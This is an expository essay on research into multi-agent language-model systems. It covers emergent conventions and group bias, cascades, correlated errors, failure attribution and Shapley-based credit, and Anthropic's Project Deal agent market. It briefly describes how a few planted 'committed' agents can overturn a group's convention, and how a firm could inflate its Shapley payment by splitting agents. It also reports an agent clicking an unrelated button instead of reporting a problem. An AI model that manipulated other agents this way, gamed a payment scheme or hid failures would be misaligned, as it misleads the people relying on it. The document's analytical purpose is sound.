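The Llama results are striking, but the Claude result is much weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Claude groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The effect also depends on the letters, since Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J split only 24 to 16.

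The preprint traces the bias in Llama 3.1 to an agent's third encounter. Suppose an agent has failed to match twice, and switched to its partner's letter after the first failure. If its latest partner said M, it chooses M next 85% of the time. If the letters are swapped, so that its latest partner said Q, it chooses Q only 45% of the time. The chance of choosing M is 56% when averaged over the eight histories an agent is likely to have by then. Other agents then meet M more often and match on it more often, so the small bias grows until every agent uses M.

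The lean towards M is a property of single agents, and a tester can find it by showing one agent a range of invented histories. In the university press release *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's, Flint Ashery said that what the models do together "can't be reduced to what they do alone". This is true only if "alone" means an agent with an empty history.

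In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 histories possible with two words and a memory of five encounters. They then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of socially loaded words. Sometimes the group exaggerated a preference that single agents already had, sometimes it developed one where they had none, and occasionally it reversed their preference. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

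Group size strongly affected which word the agents settled on. GPT-4o agents had no individual preference between "White" and "African", but groups of 3 settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of 10 72% of the time, groups of 100 98% of the time, and groups of 1,000 practically always. Chance early successes tend to decide which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, leaving only a slight bias in how agents respond to their histories. A company that tests one agent for bias, or even ten, could therefore miss a bias that would almost always appear among a thousand.

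### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group holds to an established convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only the agreed letter, then added "committed" agents that always gave the other letter. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that got all the others to switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
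|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

In a similar experiment with people, published in 2018, the threshold was about 25%. The models' thresholds vary too widely around this figure for a single threshold to describe AI agents. Llama 3.1's threshold for switching from Q to M is zero because its groups made that switch without any committed agents. Claude's two thresholds are equal, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that its groups preferred one letter over the other. For every model except Llama 3, the researchers counted only takeovers within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

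The committed agents influenced the group by staying consistent while everyone else adjusted, without arguments or special authority. Anyone who can place a few agents on a shared platform could attack it this way with little effort, although real agents usually have more reason than those in the experiment to prefer one option over another.

### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first was that the simulation's code makes agents keep only the last matching name after a success, which all but guarantees that they will repeat it. The second was that the naming game is well known in social science, so the models may have been trained on descriptions of it and be reproducing the published result. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked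 what it resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted that everyone would converge on one name. Barrie and Törnberg doubted that disguising the game would help, and suggested inventing one that could not be in any model's training data.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the update rule is a standard part of the game and applies to pairs. In their view, the open question is how pairs that agree on different names produce a group that agrees on one. They also asked the models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. A model that treated the game as having one opponent and always kept its first successful name would hinder a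 group-wide convention. Finally, they pointed out that a memorised script in which groups converge and stay converged does not explain why a minority can overturn a convention, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon the name Q unprompted.

Later work has largely answered the objection about the update rule. In the simulations by Flint and colleagues, each agent's history drops its oldest entry once it is full, and nearly all the groups still converged. The training-data objection is harder to settle, and it is a good reason not to treat these groups as stand-ins for human societies, since the models may coordinate because they have read that people do. It matters much less for predicting what AI agents will do, because deployed agents have the same training. Even an agent that recognises the game needs its partners' earlier choices to decide whether to say Q or M, so the agents influence each other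 whether or not they recognise it.

### Repeats with newer and mixed models

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) independently repeated the naming game and ran four other classic social experiments, using twelve open-weight models. At first the groups seemed to agree without negotiating, because all the agents saw the ten names in the same order and tended to pick the same ones. When each agent got its own order, groups running on seven of eight models still agreed but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and groups on the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters from the start, so their result does not have this flaw. The formation of conventions was the only finding Bin Tareaf called robust, though one model stopped forming conventions when he laid out the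 agents' persona as a table instead of a sentence.

Each of these groups ran on a single model, but agents from different companies will often run on different models. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed large, medium and small models from the same family, with eight agents of each size. They filled each agent's memory with 20 copies of a meaningless label specific to its model, so no two models started with the same label. In each encounter, one agent spoke and only the listener's memory changed. The instructions mentioned no reward for agreeing.

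In all seven model families, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the strongest model's label won most often. With only two model sizes and two labels, the larger model's label won 81% of the time for Claude 5 and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% by chance. When three models of similar size from different families played together, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, with no clear leader.

Minegishi and colleagues explain this by giving each model a weight, *w*, for how strongly it exaggerates the majority in its own memory. An agent with a weight of zero would say each label as often as it remembers it. An agent with a high weight says the commonest label more often than that, so labels from other agents take longer to change what it says. If *x* is a label's share of what the group says, and *w* the weight of the model that started with the label, the share changes at the rate

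*x* × (*wx* − the sum of *wx*² over all labels).

For Google's Gemma 4 family, the estimated weights are 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52, from the largest model to the smallest. When each label has a third of the group, the values of *wx* are 1.15, 1.06 and 0.84, and their average is 1.02. The largest model's label therefore gains share fastest, the medium one's gains slowly and the smallest one's shrinks. The largest model's label won 78% of the runs. The explanation is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from the same runs that they then explained. The ranking by size is solid, however, so if a firm with a cheap model deals regularly with a firm that has a strong one, the cheap model's agents will probably do most of the adjusting.

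### Information cascades

No name in the naming game is wrong, so an agent loses nothing by copying its partner. Copying is riskier when there is a right answer. Psychologists define conformity as giving up one's own judgement to match a group, as some participants did in Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments when they misjudged the length of lines after hearing others do so. The 97.3% switching rate measures a milder tendency to follow others when doing so is advantageous. The agent on the market-forecasting team that gave up a correct minority view is closer to Asch's case, though it may have found the others' arguments convincing.

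Economists showed in the early 1990s that even careful reasoners can end up wrong by copying one another, a process they called an information cascade. Suppose several agents must each judge whether a supplier is financially sound, and the correct answer is yes. Each agent has seen different documents, which point to the right answer 70% of the time. The agents answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers but not the documents behind them. Each counts its own evidence as one vote alongside those answers, sides with the majority, and follows its own evidence in a tie.

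The first agent has only its own evidence. The second follows its own evidence too, because it either agrees with the first or faces a tie. There are then three possibilities:

- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- They disagree, with probability 0.42.

If they agree, the third agent is outnumbered two to one whatever its documents show, so it goes along, and so does everyone after it. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore locks into the wrong answer with probability

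0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 15.5%.

This is better than the 30% error rate of a single agent, but it hardly improves as the group grows, because later agents' evidence has no effect once the group locks in. On average that happens after about three and a half agents, and after ten there is only a 1.3% chance that it hasn't. If agents tossed a coin in a tie instead of following their own evidence, the chance of locking into the wrong answer would rise to almost 25%. If 51 agents voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

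A designer can prevent a cascade by collecting every answer before revealing any, or by making agents pass on their evidence along with their conclusions. It would also help if agents understood how little a long run of matching answers proves. A hundred agents calling the supplier unsound may reflect only two more pieces of evidence against it than for it. Models that exaggerate the majority they see, as the larger ones did in the naming game, may be bad at noticing this, but that experiment had no right answer, so it could not test this.

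### Agents that err together

Collecting answers separately only helps if the agents make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 83.7%.

If the five agents always err together, their majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. Real agents probably fall somewhere between erring together and erring independently. If all five give the same answer on a random half of questions and err independently on the other half, the majority is right about 77% of the time. Adding more voters can't raise this above 85%, because on half the questions they all give the same answer, which is right only 70% of the time.

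Copies of one model can make the same mistakes without any contact. In the naming game, Llama 3 agents that had never interacted overwhelmingly picked the letter A from the alphabet, which shows how similar the copies' choices can be.

Running the agents on different models should reduce the problem, if the models really are different. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers hundreds of models from Hugging Face, including many modified versions of Llama and Qwen. A company could easily choose five models with different names and get variants of only one or two. Before relying on their votes, it should check how often the models give the same wrong answer on questions like its own.

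Copying and shared habits look the same in a record of final answers, so telling them apart requires measuring how much the agents influence each other. The two need different remedies, because hiding the agents' answers from each other stops copying but does not correct an error they are all prone to.

### Two ways to measure influence

The most direct way to measure one agent's influence on another is to alter or remove its message and rerun the next agent. The preprint's figures for Llama 3.1 allow this comparison. An agent that played Q in its first encounter chose M in its second 95.1% of the time if its partner had played M, but only 0.3% of the time if its partner had also played Q. Changing the partner's letter therefore changed the probability of choosing M by almost 95 percentage points. This figure includes the effect of the game's points, because changing the letter also turns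 a match into a mismatch. The committed-minority tests apply the same method to a whole group by altering agents instead of messages.

This method can miss influence when several messages contain the same information. If three colleagues each warn an agent about a supplier, removing any one warning may not change the agent's decision, although removing all three would. Results also depend on how early the changed answer comes. When the first two agents in a cascade are wrong, changing the first agent's answer produces a tie and lets the third agent's evidence affect the outcome, but changing the ninth agent's answer has no effect. Removing a message may also create a conversation that would never occur in practice, and the next agent may respond oddly to it. Finally, a company can rerun only its own agents.

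The alternative is to look for statistical patterns in what the agents did, without changing anything. The basic measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two agents each output 0 or 1 at random, and their task succeeds only if the outputs differ. Neither output alone helps predict success, but the two together predict it perfectly. Researchers use the term synergy for information that only the combination provides. If one agent copies the other, the second output adds nothing, and the information is redundant.

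Christoph Riedl used such measures in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), which *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarises. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and other models worked in groups of ten. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents did not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

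This is hard for identical agents because some have to change their guesses while others keep theirs, even though all of them receive the same feedback. If the target is 100, the total is 150 and all ten agents lower their guesses by 10, the total falls to 50. If they all then raise their guesses by 10, it returns to 150. Riedl gave the groups three versions of the instructions. Groups with the plain version had strong synergy over time but little alignment towards the goal. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made the groups' behaviour more stable. Performance improved only when the agents both took different roles and worked towards the same total.

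The plain groups show that a team can score high on these measures of synergy without working well. The measures are also weaker evidence of cause and effect than altering the messages and rerunning the agents, since shared feedback or a shared model can make agents' outputs move together. They describe a group's behaviour over many rounds, so a company that wants to know which message caused a mistake in a particular order would still need to do such a rerun.

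## Which agent contributed what: tracing failed team runs

To repair a failing team of agents, a company needs to know which message went wrong. It can measure a message's influence by changing it and rerunning the next agent, but a long run contains over a hundred messages, so someone first has to guess which ones to test. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could make that guess from the record of a failed run.

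The Who&When data set contains 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled a team for the particular question, and the run lasted 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 lasted up to 130 steps and came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team with an orchestrator, a web-browsing agent and other specialists.

### What counts as the decisive error

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes meet this test, they attribute the failure to the earliest one.

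Suppose a team has to find a museum's visitor numbers for 2015. At step 3 the browsing agent opens the 2014 report, at step 5 another agent misspells the museum's name, and at step 8 the orchestrator gives the 2014 figure as the answer. Correcting the spelling wouldn't fix the answer, so step 5 is not decisive. Correcting step 8 might fix it, if the orchestrator noticed the wrong year and sent the browsing agent back. But correcting step 3 would also fix it, and step 3 comes earlier, so the right label is "browsing agent, step 3".

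Three experts on AI agents labelled the runs. They divided the records among themselves and named an agent, a step and a reason for each one. They marked 15–30% of their labels as doubtful, discussed those cases until everyone agreed, and checked one another's labels. This took 84 hours.

The labels have two weaknesses. Nobody reran a team with the mistake corrected, so each label is an expert's opinion about what would have happened. Also, the definition refers to the earliest decisive mistake, but the experts' written instructions were to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may be a different one. They were to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

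### How well language models found it

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of having a model investigate a failed run. In the first, the model read the whole record at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it considered a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the record contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remained. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it was not given the right answer to the team's question.

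| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole record at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short runs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at finding the step when they weren't given the right answer to the task. Giving them the answer helped, and raised the step-at-a-time method to 25.5% on those runs. Averaged over both kinds of team, with and without the answer, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

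Reading the whole record works better for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, because a model can compare the agents before choosing one. When a model reads step by step, one false alarm ends the search. In the longest runs, all three methods scored close to zero at identifying the step responsible.

Naming the right agent is also easier than naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that one agent may speak many times, so a method can blame the right agent for the wrong step. A developer who learns only that the browsing agent failed somewhere in 130 steps still has to find the mistake. Agent-level answers are more useful when combined over many runs. Over all the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the browsing agent as the agent most often responsible, which is a reason to improve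 that agent first.

### What later methods reach

Some of the early failure to find the faulty step came from the prompts. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the record and added a short reminder of the experts' instructions. Given the right answer to each task, GPT-4o had found the faulty step in 6% of the Magentic-One runs. With these changes, it found the step in 24%.

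Other researchers have built more elaborate tools. *AgenTracer* (2025) trained a small model to trace failures. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) scores each step from the internal activity of an open model that reads the record, so experts don't have to label individual steps. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) compared their own method, EMFA, with ten earlier ones in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, without giving any method the right answers.

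| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO (2025) | 67.2% | 27.2% | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| AgenTracer (2025) | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

EMFA starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards through the steps whose information fed into it. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where someone corrected it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This produces up to four suspected causes, and the model judges whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

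Methods have improved since early 2025, but the latest gains are small in absolute terms. EMFA's lead over CHIEF in finding the faulty step amounts to two of the 58 Magentic-One runs. EMFA got its best results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse in the same system, possibly because Liao and colleagues had designed its prompts around GPT-4o. The strongest models of 2026 might do considerably better.

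Incomplete records also limit diagnosis. Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this makes at least 21% of its runs impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records. With the right answer available, their best method that only read the records named the agent in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator rerun parts of the system raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

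This makes failures between companies harder to trace. A retailer investigating a failed order can read its supplier's messages but not the prompts behind them, so it would have roughly the poorer kind of record.

### Runs with several culprits

Accuracy may also be low because the question has no single right answer. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and found 14 of them uncertain. In one run, two agents made mistakes. The orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In 9 of the 14 runs, the agents had tried several plans in turn, each with its own fatal error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the uncertain cases and only 53% of the clear ones, so ambiguity explains part of the poor performance but not all of it.

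*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the poor results come from assuming a single culprit rather than from the models. For the study, three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and marked every step that helped cause the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert might object that a team should have searched the web before writing code, while another sees nothing wrong with starting from code.

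These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement about the main cause. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of the disputed steps are probably minor faults that a colleague did not think worth marking. The models ranked the suspect steps much better than chance, but ranking several plausible steps is easier than picking the one to fix.

Researchers can blame different agents for the same failure, even with a clear record, because they define responsibility differently. Suppose the museum team also had a checker whose job was to confirm the year, and at step 6 it let the 2014 figure through. Under the Who&When definition, the browsing agent is still responsible, since correcting step 3 would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the team could have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Their rule is closer to how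 people usually judge a colleague because it is based on each agent's duties, but it requires someone to have written those duties down.

Ma and colleagues avoid the dispute by testing repairs. Their system, DoVer, proposes a cause for the failure, edits the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point, and reruns the team from there. This turned 18% of failures into successes on one set of tasks, 28% on another, and, with a different team of agents, 49% on a set of mathematics problems. In some runs, any one of several edits was enough to fix the failure. A successful repair is better evidence than an opinion based on the record, although a rerun can succeed by luck.

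### Added value and the core

If fixing either of two mistakes would have prevented a run from failing, each mistake can be blamed for the whole failure. Credit for a success is also hard to divide, because removing any one of several agents might have made the run fail. When the agents belong to different companies, dividing blame and credit becomes a dispute over money.

Suppose three companies' agents produce market reports. The writer W drafts the text, the researcher R gathers data and the checker C verifies it. A client pays for the finished report, and the values below are in thousands of dollars after running costs:

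- *v*(W) = 20
- *v*(W,R) = 60
- *v*(W,C) = 40
- *v*(W,R,C) = 100

Every group without the writer is worth 0, because nobody buys loose notes. The researcher and the checker are complements. The checker adds 20 when it joins the writer alone, but 40 when the researcher is also in the group, because it then has research to check.

Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-based Business Strategy*, analysed firms, suppliers and buyers using added value, the value of everyone together minus what the others could produce without that party:

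*v*(everyone) − *v*(everyone but *i*).

The writer's added value is 100 − 0 = 100, the researcher's is 100 − 40 = 60 and the checker's is 100 − 60 = 40. These sum to 200, twice what the client pays, so the companies can't all collect their added value.

When one agent is removed, the value of the others has to be what they can produce together. According to the management magazine strategy+business, people often look only at what each remaining party could do individually. If the checker leaves, the writer can produce 20 alone and the researcher 0, but together they can produce 60.

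Added value still limits what each company can expect. If the checker demanded 50, the writer and researcher would have 50 left between them, and they could earn 60 by dropping the checker. The core is the set of splits in which no group could earn more by leaving. A split is in the core if the writer gets at least 20, the writer and researcher together get at least 60, and the writer and checker together get at least 40. Giving the writer 20, the researcher 50 and the checker 30 meets these conditions. So does giving the writer everything, since the other two can earn nothing without it.

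The core therefore rules out some demands but leaves the companies plenty to bargain over. *Estimating Value Creation from Revealed Preferences* treats the value a firm captures as depending on both its added value and its bargaining ability.

Sometimes the core is empty, meaning that under any split of the payoff, some group of agents could do better on its own. If any two of three identical agents can finish a job worth 100, each has an added value of zero, because the other two can finish it without that agent, yet the 100 still has to go to someone. However the three split it, some pair receives less than 100 in total and could do better by leaving the third agent out.

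### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed a single answer in 1953, which is to average what each agent adds over every order of joining.

| Order of joining | Writer adds | Researcher adds | Checker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, R, C | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| W, C, R | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| R, W, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| R, C, W | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, W, R | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| C, R, W | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 56.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

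The averages sum to 100, apart from rounding. This division is also in the core, though in other cases the Shapley value can fall outside it.

Splitting the 100 into pieces by which agents each piece requires gives the same result. The writer alone produces 20. The writer and researcher together add 40, the writer and checker together add 20, and the last 20 requires all three. Dividing each piece equally among the agents it requires gives the writer 20 + 20 + 10 + 6.7 = 56.7. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this kind of breakdown to the economist John Harsanyi.

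The Shapley value is the only rule that always meets four conditions, which *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same to every group get the same share.
- **Null player:** an agent that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** an agent's share of two jobs together is the sum of its shares of each.

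The first three are easy to accept as fair. Additivity mainly keeps the result the same whether the accountants book two reports as one contract or two, and someone who doesn't need that consistency could reasonably choose another rule.

### Shapley scores for AI agents

Researchers have used the Shapley value mostly to improve teams that have a single owner. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to seven agents that traded shares. Three analysed news, prices and company accounts, three turned the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and one decided what to trade. Each group's value was its Sharpe ratio, which is its return above a risk-free rate divided by how much its returns vary. At each review, the system found the agent with the lowest Shapley value and, if that value was low enough, rewrote the agent's prompt using its past successes and failures.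 Skipping groups that could not function and reusing earlier outputs cut calls to the language model by over 80%.

*AgentSHAP* (2025) scores a single agent's tools in the same way. It measures value by how closely the agent's answer resembles the answer the agent gives with every tool available. This shows which tools change the answer, but a tool that reliably leads the agent to a wrong answer would also score highly.

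Some methods described as Shapley-based calculate something other than Shapley values. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes the full calculation as impractical for training a team, and instead credits each worker agent with the team's result minus the result without that worker. This is the worker's added value, which would be 100, 60 and 40 in the market-report example.

Added value is a better guide than the Shapley value for deciding whether to keep an agent. In the earlier example of overreaction, the supplier's agent costs 10 to run and adds only 5 to the retailer's saving. Its Shapley value is 12.5, the average of that 5 and the 20 it would save alone, so judging it by Shapley value would mean keeping an agent that costs more than it adds.

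Payments between companies are still mostly a proposal. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* lists pricing the work of different providers' agents as a possible use. It also suggests predicting an agent's contribution before inviting it to join. *Shapley-Coop* (2025) has self-interested agents negotiate payments based on estimated contributions, because an agent often can't observe what its work will be worth.

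### The cost of reruns

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the value of every possible group of agents. Three agents can form 8 groups, including the empty one, ten can form 1,024, and twenty can form more than a million. Sampling some of the groups reduces the work, but *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) argues that the minimum number of tests still grows with the number of agents for any method that can only observe each group's results.

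One test per group is not enough either, because results vary between runs. Suppose the values in the market-report example are averages, and a typical run differs from its group's average by about 20 (the standard deviation). If the companies test each group that includes the writer once, the standard error of the checker's share is 10.5, on a true share of 16.7. The checker also has roughly a one in four chance of appearing to deserve more than the researcher. Ten runs of each group reduce that chance to about 1%. Reducing the standard error to 1 would take around 110 runs of each group, or 440 reports written only to calculate the shares.

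A sensible precaution is to measure how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025), which values sources of training data instead of agents, does this by repeating the same training procedure three times. If two agents' shares differ by no more than this variation, the difference is not a sound basis for paying one more than the other.

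### Agents that expect a score

Once payments depend on Shapley values, a company can raise its share without improving the report. Suppose the writer's company replaces its agent with a drafting agent and an editing agent, both of which are necessary for any sale, and the report is as good as before. Every piece of value that required the writer now requires two of the company's agents, and Shapley values split each piece equally among the agents it requires. The company still gets all of the 20 that the writer produced alone. It now gets two thirds, instead of half, of the 40 that also required the researcher and of the 20 that also required the checker. It gets half, instead of a third, of the 20 that required all three. Its total share rises from 56.7 to 70, while the researcher's falls to 18.3 and the checker's to 11.7.

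The companies could prevent this by agreeing to count each company once, however many agents it deploys. That works only if they know who owns each agent. Other manipulations are harder to prevent. For example, a research company might deliver its data in a format that other agents can't use without its help, so that any group without it does worse.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) found that dividing blame by the Shapley value doesn't guarantee that an agent gets less blame when it performs better, so this method can fail to reward agents for doing well. There is little evidence yet on how language-model agents behave when they expect to receive a blame score.

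### Contribution and desert

A correct measure of contribution may still be a poor measure of what an agent's owner deserves. The writer gets the largest share because nobody else in the example can write. Suppose a second company offers an identical writer, which can also earn 20 on its own. The four agents can then produce 120 together, 100 from a full report and 20 from the writer left working alone. Without the first writer, the other three can still produce 100. The first writer's added value therefore falls from 100 to 20, though it works as well as before. Few people would call added value a measure of merit, but it describes bargaining power well. The fall is consistent with Brandenburger and Stuart's theory, since they trace a firm's added value to the differences between it and other firms.

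Blame also depends on more than causal effect. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, build on a definition that considers what an agent believed and what a better action would have cost. The blame for not taking a particular alternative is

*δ* × (*N* − extra cost) / *N*,

where *δ* is how much less likely the agent believed the alternative would have made the bad outcome, and *N* sets how much cost matters as an excuse. The agent's blame is the highest value over all its alternatives. A judge can also use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had, which is necessary for a drunk driver who felt perfectly safe, and probably more practical for a language model.

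Suppose a false figure reached the client. The checker could have looked it up for $5 and should have expected this to cut the risk of an error from 10% to 1%. The researcher could have bought access to a second database for $80, cutting the risk from 10% to 2%. If *N* is $100, the checker's blame is 0.09 × 0.95 ≈ 0.086 and the researcher's is 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.016, so the checker is about five times as blameworthy. If *N* is $1,000, the figures are 0.090 and 0.074, so the two are almost equally to blame. The formula does not set *N*, which depends on how much expense people think an agent should bear to avoid the harm.

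Friedenberg and Halpern are concerned with harms that no individual could have prevented. In their example, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects ten others to overfish anyway, so he believes his own restraint would change nothing, and the formula gives him almost no blame. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assess the blame of the whole group, based on what it could have achieved by coordinating and how hard that would have been, and then divide it using the Shapley value. The fishermen share substantial blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but very little if no two of them spoke the same language.

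## Agents on both sides of a market: Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace

Buyers and sellers divide the value of a deal by agreeing on a price, so nobody has to calculate a Shapley value. Two experiments used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the real belongings of people who worked in one office. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a project based mostly at Microsoft, simulated hundreds of customers and businesses. *Project Deal* provides better evidence on how a stronger agent moves the price, while *Magentic Marketplace* provides better evidence on how a market's rules affect whether people get what they asked for.

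### Sixty-nine employees and four markets

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Its language model, Claude, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Their answers went into their agents' instructions. The agents then traded for a week in channels on Slack, the office messaging program. Software repeatedly picked an agent at random, and that agent could list an item, make an offer or accept one. Agents closed deals without asking the employees they represented, who could not step in.

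Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the owners met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. Participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey.

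Nobody carried out the deals in the other three markets, so all the evidence comparing the two models comes from deals that existed only on Slack. This is probably a minor weakness, since each person's agent worked from the same interview in all four markets.

### What a stronger model was worth

People closed 2.07 more deals on average when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. Comparing prices for the same item across the markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each difference is about a fifth of that. For example, Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60 and several agents bid it up to $65, while Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35.

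The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated effect of the buyer's model, but it is less reliable because the two averages cover different goods. Even the smaller estimates may be too high, because the models were assigned at random but the agents chose which deals to pursue, and Opus may have found better opportunities.

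Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference. Items from sellers who gave such instructions sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1, which could easily be chance. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less either. This result is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions and may have differed in other ways. It also conflicts with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

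### A bicycle at $38 or $65

In one case, a seller's agent sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when the agent ran on Haiku and $65 when it ran on Opus. Suppose, using invented limits, that the seller would have accepted as little as $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $70.

| Result | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku sells for $38 | $8 | $32 | $40 |
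| Opus sells for $65 | $35 | $5 | $40 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the stronger model, the seller gains $27 and the buyer loses the same amount, so the total surplus stays at $40. A better agent adds surplus only if it brings about a deal that would not otherwise have happened, or matches an item with someone who values it more.

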